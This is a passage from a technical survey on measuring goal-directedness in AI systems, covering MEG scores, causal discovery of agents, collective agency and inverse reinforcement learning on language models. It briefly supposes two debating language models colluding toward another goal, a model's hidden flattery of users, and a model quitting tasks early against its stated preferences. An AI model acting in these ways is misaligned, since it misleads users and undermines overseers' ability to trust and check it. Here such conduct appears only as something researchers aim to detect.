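It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the Blocksworld study on models from 2026. A more recent behavioural test, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, uses none of these three scores. It compared GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with optimal policies in grid worlds where the model could see the whole grid. The model's moves became less accurate as the grids got larger and had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

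The paper treats ability as a confounder, since constant failure may mean only that a task is too hard. The most informative result came from a task the model could clearly do, since it succeeded every time it needed a key to open a door. When the door was removed and the key became useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. An object that looked like a goal therefore affected the model's behaviour even though the object had no value in the task.

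*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes a test that rates systems on five observable dimensions instead of giving them a single score. The test converts these ratings into levels, so that human oversight can be matched to a system's level. Chiappetta and Mahari argue that design choices such as persistent memory, planning depth and freedom to use tools determine how far a system pursues organised goals. Their levels are meant for accountability, whereas the three scores above each test a specific claim about behaviour.

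### Missing cheese, black holes and brie

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They use several examples to criticise MEG. In one, the mouse is in a maze without cheese. Every strategy is then equally good at getting cheese, so they conclude that wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese, and that any agent counts as goal-directed towards anything it can't influence.

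The formula doesn't support that conclusion. If no action affects the utility, every policy does equally well, and the most random of them is the uniform policy. That policy predicts the mouse's actions no better than guessing, so MEG is zero whatever the mouse does. Rajcic and Søgaard concede in a footnote that the score is zero, but argue that zero is also the highest possible score in that maze, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. A score of zero is more naturally read as no evidence of goal-directedness. A mouse that systematically searches an empty maze may well want cheese, but a tester would have to put cheese in some mazes to find out.

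The other two scores handle the missing cheese less well. Suppose the mouse goes left five times and right five times. An agent description on which all moves are equally good gives that sequence a probability of 1/1024, while the device description, averaged over all rates of going left, gives it 1/2772. A straightforward Bayesian comparison would therefore favour an agent by 2.7 to 1. Orseau and colleagues' exact formula avoids this only because it reserves some probability for wrong moves even when no move is wrong. In Everitt and colleagues' formula, R_actual, R_able and R_random are all equal, so the score is zero divided by zero. It is undefined here, though Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that this measure could in theory handle such cases because it allows for limited abilities.

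They also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. MEG is again zero, and it would be zero even if the modeller had mistakenly drawn an arrow from the mouse's choice to the outcome, because every choice has the same expected utility. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that the answer depends on how the modeller describes the world, and they are partly right. If the modeller adds a variable for how long the mouse takes to fall in, a mouse that always takes the slower route could have a MEG of 0.69 with respect to staying alive longer. MEG has a definite value for each set of variables, but the modeller has to choose the set.

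Their strongest objection concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that goes to a piece of cheddar may want that piece, any cheddar, any cheese or just an end to its hunger. If the maze only contains cheddar, utility functions for "cheddar" and "cheese" assign the same values to every outcome and so get the same MEG. Putting cheddar on one side and brie on the other separates the two goals. A mouse that always chooses the cheddar then scores 0.69 for "cheddar" and zero for "any cheese", because it gets cheese either way. But there is always another distinction to test, such as the brand of cheddar.

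The unknown-utility score tends to favour narrower descriptions of a goal. In the cliff experiments, when the goal covered four squares, the true reward scored 18.9, while the narrower utility function found by the search scored 35.4. The narrowest possible goal, to perform exactly the actions that the system performs, gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues prevent this by leaving actions out of the utility function's variables, and mention penalising complex utility functions as an alternative. Orseau and colleagues can apply such a penalty through the weights they give to goals. Either way, researchers have to decide in advance how much detail to allow. Everitt and colleagues largely avoid the problem because the prompt states the goal and the task defines the result, although they still have to choose how to split the task.

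In a last example, two mice watch each other and compete for the same cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a diagram with a single agent can't represent how the mice influence each other, and that the calculation grows exponentially when both adapt. A tester can still score one mouse's frozen policy by treating the other mouse as part of the environment, but that score would become unreliable if the second mouse adapted to the first.

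Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system. Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective, and MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, so they disagree with Rajcic and Søgaard less than it first appears. A measure that depends on a model can still yield testable predictions. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching agents interact in realistic simulations instead, though they accept that simulations may not match future use. Someone would also still have to choose what to record.

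### Which score for which question

| Question | Score | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does a goal or a simple reaction explain this behaviour better? | Agent-versus-device probability | Lists of plausible goals and reactions, and a model of the environment |
| How much does a particular goal help to predict this policy? | MEG | An environment in which she can run policies, and outcomes to score |
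| Does a model use the abilities it has on a task that somebody set it? | GD, the capability-conditioned score | A task that splits into parts she can test separately |

The scores could differ widely for the same system, such as the CoinRun network that ran past the moved coin to the end of the level. The agent-versus-device comparison would probably favour an agent if "reach the right-hand end" were on the list of goals, and might favour a device if "get the coin" were the only one. MEG for collecting the coin would be high in the training levels and much lower once the coin moved, while MEG for moving right would be high in both. GD would probably be low on the moved-coin levels, because the network had the skills to reach the coin but didn't use them to do so. A tester who looked only at GD could conclude that the network had hardly any goal, when it actually had the wrong one.

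## Recovering a game with more than one agent

When two mice compete for the same cheese and both keep learning, each mouse's best move depends on what the other does. The mechanised causal graph then has arrows between the two policies, and changing one mouse's payoff can change how both behave.

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Frederik Hytting Jørgensen, Sebastian Weichwald and Lewis Hammond work through a standard game of this kind. Two players each choose opera or football. If both choose opera, player 1 earns 2 and player 2 earns 1. If both choose football, player 1 earns 1 and player 2 earns 2. If they choose differently, neither earns anything.

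Suppose player 2 chooses opera with probability y. Player 1 then earns 2y on average from opera and 1 − y from football, so opera is better when y is above one third. Because player 1's better choice depends on y, there is an arrow from player 2's policy to player 1's, and the same reasoning gives one in the other direction. Each player's payoff rule also has an arrow to that player's own policy. Player 2's payoff rule has no arrow to player 1's policy, because it makes no difference to player 1 once the experimenter has fixed what player 2 does.

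Now suppose both players usually choose opera, and the experimenter adds 3 to player 1's payoff for choosing football. Football is now better for player 1 whatever player 2 does, so player 1 switches, and player 2 follows to match. Someone comparing behaviour before and after would see both policies change and might conclude that player 2 cares about player 1's payoff. Leave-one-out discovery avoids this mistake by fixing player 1's policy while testing player 2's. With neural networks, that means freezing one network while the other trains.

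The original game also has three equilibria: both choose opera, both choose football, or each chooses their own favourite two thirds of the time. Two training runs could settle on different equilibria even under identical conditions, so an experimenter who changed something between runs could mistake such a difference for an effect of her change. The game also falls outside Theorem 1 because it has more than one solution.

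### An actor and a critic

An actor-critic system in reinforcement learning has two parts that adapt to each other. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor uses those estimates to choose an action. Kenton and colleagues analyse a version that acts only once. The actor's action A affects the state S, which determines the reward R. The critic outputs a list of estimates Q, one for each action. The actor's utility is Y = Q(A), the estimate for the action it chose. The critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when that estimate equals the reward.

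In the mouse-on-ice example, going right gets the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%, so an accurate critic estimates 0.70 for right and 0.30 for left, and the actor goes right. If the experimenter moves the cheese mostly to the left and retrains both the actor and the critic, the estimates swap and the actor goes left. If she moves the cheese but retrains only the actor, it keeps going right, because it responds only to the critic's estimates, which haven't changed. The rule for the cheese therefore has an arrow to the critic's policy but not to the actor's.

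The discovery algorithms label both the action and the list of estimates as decisions. The action's utility is the critic's estimate, and the estimates' utility is their accuracy. No chain of terminal arrows connects the two decision-utility pairs, so the algorithms find two agents, neither of which has the reward as its utility.

If the experimenter's only variables are the action, the state and the reward, the actor appears to respond directly to the ice and the cheese. The critic still updates its estimates whenever she changes a rule, but she doesn't record them.

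| Variables included | What the algorithms find |
|---|---|
| Action, state, reward, estimates and both utilities | An actor that seeks high estimates and a critic that seeks accurate ones |
| Action, state and reward | One agent that seeks reward |

Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions correct. They developed the example in response to Paul Christiano, who had questioned safety analysis based on influence diagrams. He pointed to an apparently reasonable diagram in which only the critic is an agent, and neither the state nor the reward lies on the path from the critic's estimates to its utility. Under the standard analysis, the critic therefore has no incentive to influence them. Yet the system as a whole does try to influence both. The two-agent diagram avoids this false conclusion only because the single-agent analysis doesn't apply to it. An analysis for several agents would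 have to capture the actor and critic's joint influence. The coarse diagram gives the expected answer, an incentive to control the state and the reward.

### Two games the algorithm gets wrong

Algorithm 2 can separate the actor from the critic because they have different utilities. Kenton and colleagues show that it fails when two agents have the same utility. In an assistance game, a human knows what she wants, and a robot can only infer it from what she does. Each acts twice, and both receive the same utility. All four decisions have terminal arrows from that utility, so the algorithm assigns them to a single agent.

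Assumption 1 excludes this game. Kenton and colleagues think the mechanised graph is right. The error is in how Algorithm 2 groups decisions, which treats the human and the robot as one agent. This could mislead a safety analyst, because a single agent would normally know its own preferences, whereas the robot can misunderstand what the human wants.

They suggest a possible repair based on sufficient recall, a condition under which the arrows among one agent's own policies never form a loop. Suppose the human raises one hand for tea and two for coffee. The robot's best interpretation depends on her convention, and her best gesture depends on how the robot will interpret it, so their policies form a loop. This would suggest that they are separate agents, since a single agent that remembered what it wanted wouldn't need the gesture. But a forgetful agent can also produce a loop. If a language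 model loses its conversation and continues from notes it wrote to a file, its best way of writing notes depends on how it will read them, and vice versa. The repair might therefore split one model into two agents.

The second failure involves an agent whose utility isn't downstream of its own decision. Suppose a baker chooses between good and poor flour, which cost her the same, and a shop decides whether to stock her bread. The shop can't check each loaf, but it learns how well the bread usually sells. It gains 1 from stocking bread made with good flour, loses 1 from stocking bread made with poor flour, and gets 0 if it doesn't stock the bread. The baker earns 1 whenever the shop stocks her bread.

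If the experimenter fixes the shop's policy, the baker earns the same with either flour, so the algorithm finds the shop but labels the baker's choice and her income as chance variables. A baker who thought ahead would still use good flour, since the shop would otherwise stop buying. Her policy affects her income by changing the shop's policy, but Assumptions 2 and 3 exclude agents that plan around this effect.

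Kenton and colleagues do not establish which agents learn to influence their utility in this way. An experimenter could test whether the baker does by letting the shop adapt as well. If customers began to prefer bread made with cheap flour and the baker switched before the shop changed its orders, she would probably be anticipating its response. A baker who switched only after losing sales might just be reacting to the lower income.

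### When a group counts as one agent

Kenton and colleagues presented the coarse actor-critic diagram without proving that it was a valid summary of the detailed one. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that it is, as part of a general account of collective agency. They count a group as an agent if one can predict its joint behaviour by assuming that the group rationally pursues a goal. They are mainly concerned that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a larger agent whose goals and capabilities differ from those of any member.

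Their definition compares a detailed causal model with a simpler one. Each variable in the simple model stands for a group of variables in the detailed model, the groups don't overlap, and the modeller can leave some variables out. She also needs one rule for translating values and another for translating mechanism interventions. The simple model is a mechanised abstraction if, for every intervention y that the translation covers,

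P(translated outcomes of the detailed model, after y) = P(outcomes of the simple model, after the translation of y).

Intervening on the detailed system and then summarising the result gives the same answer as summarising first and then intervening. If there are several equilibria, the whole set of possible results must match. The abstraction is strong if every intervention on the simple model corresponds to at least one on the detailed model.

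For the actor-critic system, the simple model keeps only the action, the state and the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this model is a strong mechanised abstraction, in which the action is always a best response with the reward as its utility. For the mouse, both models predict that it goes right when the cheese is mostly on the right, and left when the cheese has moved.

The proof assumes that the critic correctly estimates the reward for every action, although the critic's utility depends only on its estimate for the action taken. Suppose that after the cheese moves, the critic estimates 0.30 for right, which is correct, and 0.20 for left, which should now be 0.70. The actor keeps going right, so the critic gets no feedback on its estimate for left. Neither part can do better by changing alone, but together they get the cheese only 30% of the time. An actor-critic system that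 doesn't explore enough may therefore fail to behave like a single reward-seeking agent.

A shared utility doesn't guarantee a collective agent either. In another example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two players each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing otherwise. One agent in control of both choices would always choose 1 for both. Two players who each respond to what the other is doing could also both settle on 0, since neither gains by switching alone, so the one-agent model isn't a valid abstraction. It becomes valid if each player chooses assuming the other will then respond optimally. Algorithm 2 would merge the players in both cases, because it checks only whether they share a utility.

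Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group isn't a non-trivial agent, meaning one whose policy changes in at least some circumstances, if two conditions hold. The first is that no component has a rule that responds to changes in the other components' rules. The second is that the summary distinguishes every situation that the components distinguish. To see why the second condition matters, suppose several toys with sensors always roll towards the cheese, and the summary records only that cheese is present. If the cheese moves, the group seems to change its policy, although every toy follows the same rule as before.

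### Countries as agents

To measure collective agency, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and are harmed by total world pollution. An intervention reduces how much individual citizens benefit, as a tax or a campaign might. The detailed model calculates an equilibrium among the citizens of all five countries, given the voting rule.

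The simple model treats each country as one agent with utility A × q − B × q² − D × Q², where q is its own pollution and Q is the world total. Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives the country's best response,

q = A/(2B) − (D/B) × Q.

The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to learn how an intervention on individual citizens should change each country's ratio A/B, and tested it on 500 others. They compared its predictions with a baseline that always predicted the pollution levels that occur without any intervention. The table gives the average absolute error, summed over the five countries.

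| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule uses payments to make honest voting worthwhile and picks the level that maximises the citizens' total utility. Adding up the citizens' utilities gives a formula of the same form as the country's, so the simple model is exact, and the 0.062 measures only how well the network learned it. The median vote is a better test because it isn't guaranteed to behave like one agent. The small error for the median vote is good evidence that treating the countries as agents predicts their response to these interventions.

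Under the random dictator rule, a single citizen decides each vote, so in any one vote the country behaves exactly like one agent. A citizen with different preferences may decide the next vote, and no fixed goal predicts both. The baseline error is also nearly four times as large as for the other rules, probably because the outcome depends more on which citizen is drawn than on the intervention. The failure therefore means that the country has no stable goal that the network could learn, although its behaviour is not aimless.

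These are simulations with known formulas and one kind of intervention, and Jørgensen and colleagues describe them as a proof of concept.

### Learning about several agents from data

In these examples, somebody already knew the rules of the game. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh (2026) tried to learn some of them from recordings of several agents. This is difficult because agents often act together for reasons the recordings don't show. For example, Ghosh describes a driving model that learns to accelerate because the next car moves, although the real cause is a green light.

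Two examples in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrate that watching another agent may not be enough to work out how its policy would perform, and that an observer can know the effects of every possible action without knowing which actions other agents will take.

Ghosh's solution is to make the agents' behaviour more varied. At each step, an agent takes a random action with probability σ and otherwise follows its expert policy. Suppose two agents' expert policies always make the same choice between two options. The effects of their actions can then be told apart only from steps where the agents choose differently. If their random actions are independent coin tosses, this happens in a proportion σ(1 − σ/2) of steps, which is about 10 steps in 1,000 when σ = 0.01 and 375 when σ = 0.5.

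Ghosh tested this in three simulated tasks: opening two doors in the right order, navigating to a goal without colliding, and passing another agent in a narrow corridor. A time-series algorithm searched for causal links from earlier steps to later ones. It ignored links within a single step, on the assumption that physical effects take at least one step while coordination between agents happens immediately. Graph error, the distance between the recovered graph and the true one, fell steadily in every task as σ increased. The same happened with two, three and four agents in the navigation task.

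In the navigation task, prediction error against an adversarial policy unlike anything in the training data also fell, by up to two orders of magnitude. But a model without a graph did equally well when trained on the same data. Across 1,240 trained models, those with better graphs tended to predict better (rank correlation 0.62), but the correlation disappeared once Ghosh compared models with the same σ. More varied behaviour improved both the graphs and the predictions, so good predictions aren't evidence that a model has found the right causal structure.

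The graph helped when agents saw only part of the environment, but a deliberately corrupted graph made predictions worse in every group of environments. Rearranging the environment reversed the benefit of randomness. At σ = 0.01, the typical error in new layouts was 1.9 times that in the training layout, and at σ = 0.99 it was 5.3 times. Too much randomness can also prevent the cooperation the experimenter wants to study, most visibly in the corridor, where agents must negotiate who goes first.

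The recovered graph shows how actions affect later states and recorded rewards. In terms of Algorithm 1, its arrows connect object-level variables. The agents can't adapt to the random actions, so the method doesn't recover arrows between policies or identify what any agent values.

*Artificial Empathy*, by Peter Kuhn, Chris Pang and Sonakshi Chauhan, comes closer to finding the agents themselves. It uses one trained agent as a starting guess about what agents are like. This agent learned to collect three pieces of food in a 15 × 15 grid. A second agent, the expert, learned to reach the lower-left edge. The observing system starts with the first agent's weights and watches the expert without access to the expert's actions or rewards. A decoy moves at random in the same grid.

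For each observation, the system estimates how much an agent would value the result of each possible action. It turns those values into probabilities, uses them to predict what will happen next, and adjusts its weights when the prediction is wrong. Penalties keep the weights close to the first agent's and push the probabilities towards a single action.

The researchers then let the system play the expert's game. Averaged over five runs, it did far better than a random walk after 35 episodes and approached the expert's performance. To imitate the expert, it probably had to learn which movements were useful and ignore the decoy. But the decoy moved at random, which made it easy to dismiss. A clockwork toy that always rolled to the same edge would be a harder test, because the system could describe it as an agent with a goal even though it never adapts. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that they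 tested only one genuine agent at a time, in a grid the system could see completely, and with a hand-picked starting agent of similar design.

### Too many agents to model

Ghosh argues that hand-built causal graphs are often intractable for systems of many agents because there are too many possible combinations. In leave-one-out discovery, each extra agent with one decision and one utility adds two mechanisms, which multiplies the number of training conditions by at least four. Testing what influences one agent's policy takes at least 8 conditions with two agents and at least 524,288 with ten.

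Abstraction can reduce this number. If ten agents act as two teams, and each team behaves like one agent, the simplified model has four mechanisms and needs 8 conditions per team. A valid abstraction would also let the experimenter predict the effects of new interventions without finding a new equilibrium among all ten agents.

But she has to find the teams first, and there are 115,975 ways to divide ten agents into groups. To check a proposed division, she still has to intervene on the detailed system. Jørgensen and colleagues could run their whole voting study on a laptop in a few minutes, because they could get each equilibrium from formulas or a short calculation. With neural networks, each equilibrium could require training every agent. An abstraction that worked for the tested interventions might also fail for others.

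In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and Büchler (2025) learn a simplified causal model from a trained policy. They randomly perturbed the actions of policies that controlled a pendulum or a table-tennis robot, then fitted a simple model of how the perturbations affected total reward. The model can reveal biases and failures in one policy, but it doesn't show how several policies would adapt to each other.

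For multi-agent reinforcement learning, Jørgensen and colleagues suggest treating each whole trained policy as a single move in a larger game, and adding new policies as needed. Three saved policies for each of two agents, for example, give nine pairings to run, however many actions each policy takes in an episode. They also note that their models describe equilibria, not learning. The framework therefore doesn't represent agents that train together and cycle between strategies without settling.

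They also discuss groups of language models but did not test any. One possible use is in debate, a proposed safety method in which two models argue opposite sides so that a judge can find the truth. Debate relies on the models being opponents, so it could fail if they worked together towards some other goal. Each frozen model has a fixed rule for turning a conversation into a reply, but the result that rules out collective agents applies only if the summary also distinguishes every conversation that the models treat differently. A summary short enough to be useful would leave out most of those differences, so the result would not apply. A more direct test would be to increase the reward for exposing the opponent's mistakes, tell both models about the change, and check whether they challenge each other more.

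## Inferring the goal from behaviour

When the discovery algorithm labels a variable as a utility, the experimenter learns that the system adjusts its policy for the sake of that variable, but not how much the system values each outcome. In the mouse world, the label on "getting the cheese" is correct both for a mouse that loves cheese and for one that avoids it. She also can't tell from the label how much warmth or safety either mouse would give up, and the variable may be a proxy for another that she left out of her model. To predict what the system will do when outcomes conflict, she needs a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome.

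Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a reward function from observed behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is optimal, or nearly so, for some reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. This set is usually large, which they treated as the key difficulty.

### One behaviour, many rewards

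Suppose a mouse starts at a junction with paths to three rooms. One has cheese, one has a warm nest and one is bare. The mouse always goes to the cheese and stays there. A reward of 1 for the cheese and 0 for the other rooms explains this, but so do many other rewards. To narrow these down, the experimenter changes the maze. First she closes the path to the cheese, and the mouse goes to the nest. Then she reopens the path so that it leads to the cheese with a known probability and otherwise to the bare room. The mouse still goes to the nest when the chance of cheese is 50%, but takes the reopened path when the chance is 70%.

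| Reward for cheese, nest, bare room | Picks cheese from all three | Picks nest over bare room | Picks nest over 50% gamble | Picks 70% gamble over nest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | fits | fits (a tie) | doesn't fit | fits |
| 1, 0, 0.9 | fits | doesn't fit | doesn't fit | fits |
| 1, 0.9, 0 | fits | fits | fits | doesn't fit |
| 1, 0.6, 0 | fits | fits | fits | fits |
| 25, 17, 5 | fits | fits | fits | fits |
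| 0, 0, 0 | fits (a tie) | fits (a tie) | fits (a tie) | fits (a tie) |

All six rewards fit the mouse's behaviour in the first maze, and the other three mazes rule out half of them. No further maze will distinguish between the rewards in the last three rows. The fifth reward is the fourth multiplied by 20 with 5 added, so the two differ only in their units. The constant reward can't be ruled out because a mouse that has no preferences could behave in any way, including the way this one did.

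Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this remaining ambiguity is superficial. They distinguish it from the ambiguity left by testing in too few environments, which an experimenter can reduce. In this example, if the cheese is worth 1 and the bare room 0, any value for the nest between 0.5 and 0.7 still fits the observed choices, and more gambles would narrow the range.

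For tasks with many steps, Ng and Russell's condition is that a policy π is optimal for a reward R exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

P_a lists the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action a, and P_π does the same for the policy's chosen action. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the policy collects from each state. The condition therefore requires the policy's action to lead, on average, to next states at least as good as those any other action would reach. Setting R to zero always satisfies the condition. Each new environment adds inequalities, and only rewards that satisfy all of them remain possible.

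### Which environments help

Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who could build any environment would need few of them to infer a system's goal. She first offers the system choices between pairs of states, with many pairs in each environment, and keeps the winners until one best state remains. She finds the worst state the same way. Then she offers the system a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst, halving the range of possible values for each state with every new environment. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, this takes about 21 environments, 7 for each of the three steps.

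Real experimenters have less freedom to change the environment. In Amin and Singh's simulations, the experimenter could only add walls to a 10 × 10 grid where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Even the best single maze left an error of more than 5 in the estimated reward of at least one square. For this restricted case, they propose choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate reward functions as possible, and prove that this is close to the best strategy.

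The calculation also needs the right discount factor, γ. In one of their examples, an agent always walks to square x until walls put x 11 steps away and square y only 4, and then it goes to y. If γ = 0.8, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷ = 21% as much as x. If γ = 0.9, it must be worth at least 48%. The same choice can therefore come from a patient system that values y highly or an impatient one that values it less.

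Some randomness in behaviour makes the goal easier to infer. If a system chooses better actions more often than worse ones, its error rate shows how strongly it prefers them, provided the observer is right about why it errs. For example, a mouse may often miss the cheese because it is not very hungry or because it cannot smell well.

Over several steps the ambiguity returns, because the observer can assign any long-run value v(s) to each state s and still find a reward that fits:

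r(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next state).

Here λ measures how random the system's choices are, and π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. This leaves one free number per state. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that observing behaviour under the same reward in two suitably different environments determines these numbers up to a constant, which is a reason to test a system in both. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) give a check for whether two environments differ in the required way, which an experimenter can run beforehand on their transition probabilities. The check is unreliable when these probabilities are estimated, because small errors can change its result.

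Rolland and colleagues also prove that if some part of the environment changes regardless of what the system does, the reward can't be identified from the system's behaviour, however many environments it is observed in. Suppose a light in a mouse's cage goes on and off on a timer. A mouse that loves the light behaves exactly like one that hates it, since neither can control it, and changing the timer doesn't help. To tell them apart, the experimenter would have to give the mouse a switch for the light.

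All these results assume that the reward is the same in every environment. This is doubtful for networks that are retrained when the consequences of their actions change, since each may acquire a different goal. The assumption is more plausible for a frozen network, but an observer who also assumes that the network chooses optimally would mistake any errors it makes in an unfamiliar maze for preferences.

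### Recovering rewards from language models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They fit a reward model to people's comparisons of responses, then train the language model to write responses that score well. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) use the term "inverse reinforcement learning" for the first step, inferring a reward from human data. To learn a finished model's goal, a tester has to infer a reward from the model's own output instead.

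Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried this on two Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, tiny by current standards. They first trained each model to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier to supply the reward. Then they treated the classifier as unknown and tried to recover it. Their reconstructed reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the original model's internal representation of a text. They adjusted the weights until non-toxic text scored higher than toxic text, using the non-toxic text as a stand-in for what the model writes after training and the toxic text for what it wrote before.

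The recovered rewards sorted toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger, although the paper's abstract gives a figure of up to 85%. Joselowitz and colleagues also used the recovered rewards to train models again, and measured how often those models produced toxic text on a standard set of prompts.

| Model | Before training | Trained on the classifier | Trained on the recovered reward |
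|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million weights | 12.38% | 6.71% | 6.15% |
| 410 million weights | 23.65% | 22.16% | 22.29% |

For the smaller model, the recovered reward worked about as well as the true one. The larger model gives much weaker evidence because training on the classifier had hardly changed its behaviour, yet its recovered reward had the higher accuracy. This is probably because the training sentences came from a pool of 750 toxic and 750 non-toxic examples, which Joselowitz and colleagues intended as perfect demonstrations. Their accuracy figures therefore probably measure how well the method learns from clean examples more than how well it infers a goal from a model's actual output. When they started from a poorly trained 70-million-weight model, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing.

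Joselowitz and colleagues also kept the reward from each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of these rewards classified the sentences about equally well (F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, was above 0.80) but assigned them quite different scores. Three penalised toxic text heavily, three gave high scores to harmless text, and two did neither to the same degree. The rewards varied because the examples did not determine a single one. Joselowitz and colleagues see the range as a strength because it might reflect the variety of human preferences, but that is hard to accept here, since the true reward came from one classifier.

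### Later methods

Several of the same researchers later reported a range of rewards instead of picking one. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) start by assuming that no feature of a text matters more than another, then use Bayes' rule to update a probability distribution over the reward's weights as they compare responses from the trained and original models. A wide distribution means that many rewards fit. They repeat the update over several rounds of data and check that the distribution keeps narrowing. They then train the original model on the average reward and report that toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward.

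A shrinking distribution can be misleading, though. Suppose the trained model's responses are always both less toxic and shorter, by the same amount. The data then fix only the sum of the two weights, and a model trained purely for brevity would fit as well as one trained purely against toxicity. If each weight starts with a standard deviation of 1 and the data fix the sum to within 0.1, each weight's true standard deviation is still 0.71. But Bou and colleagues approximate the distribution by treating the weights as independent, and the best such approximation would give each weight a standard deviation of only 0.1. The tester would wrongly conclude that the data had determined both weights. Responses that are less toxic but longer would make it possible to tell the two weights apart.

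*Learning from Failures* (2025) criticises earlier methods for treating every pair of responses as equally informative. It gives special attention to failures, which it uses to narrow the set of possible rewards. This is much like choosing a maze in which two explanations predict different behaviour.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start from an assumed link between reward and behaviour. If training makes responses more likely in proportion to the exponential of their reward, then a response's reward is the logarithm of

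(its probability after training) / (its probability before),

plus a constant for each prompt. A response that goes from 20% to 60% therefore gets ln 3 = 1.10 more reward than one whose probability didn't change. To avoid calculating these probabilities, they train a separate network to pick out the trained model's response from a group that otherwise comes from the original model.

Beigi and colleagues report a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true rewards, and the models they trained on the reconstructed rewards won close to half of their comparisons with the originals. They accept that other rewards could produce the same behaviour, and aim only for one that explains what training changed, which is a narrower target than the model's goal. If the model already flattered its users before training, and training neither encouraged nor discouraged this, the ratio would be 1 and the reconstructed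 reward would not reveal the flattery.

These methods also lack the altered environments that made progress possible in the maze. When a language model writes text, each word it chooses is added to the end, and nobody can change that rule. Bou and colleagues model the whole exchange as a single choice of response to a prompt. To vary what a response leads to, a tester would have to connect the model to tools or describe new consequences in the prompt, then infer the reward from how the model's choices change.

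### Utilities fitted to choices

A tester can also ask a model which of two outcomes it prefers, repeat this for many pairs, and give the outcomes scores that together predict the answers. Brown and Young did the same with mazes and coloured shapes. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) fitted such scores, called utilities, to language models' choices.

The tester can check the fitted scores by using them to predict the model's choices on pairs held back from the fit. Suppose a model picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. In the usual formula, the scores in each pair differ by ln 4 = 1.39, so A and C differ by 2.77 and the model should pick A over C 94% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, no single scale describes its choices.

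A utility function can fit a model's answers well and still reflect how the questions were asked more than what the model prefers. Suppose the model picks A in 90% of replies when A comes first and in 20% when it comes second. A tester who always lists A first would report a strong preference, while averaging over both orders gives 55%. This is a realistic worry, because Foster's models mostly chose the first option when their payoffs were balanced. The tester should also reword the outcomes, allow the model to say that it has no preference, and check whether its answers match what it does when the choice has an effect. If a model says it would rather help a user than finish quickly but stops early whenever it can, the fitted utility is a poor guide to its actions.

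### When beliefs are unknown too

Even if the tester knows the goal, she may not be able to predict the system's choices in a new situation, because they also depend on what the system believes its actions will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how far these choices can be predicted. It assumes that the system acts as if it maximised its average utility according to some causal model of the world. It also assumes that the system is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in the environment where the tester observes it. The tester can see the decisions, their results and the utility.

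In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments for five equally common kinds of patient. An outcome of 1 means the patient does well.

| Kind of patient | Blood pressure level | Result with treatment 0 | Result with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | B | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | A | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | B | 0 | 0 |

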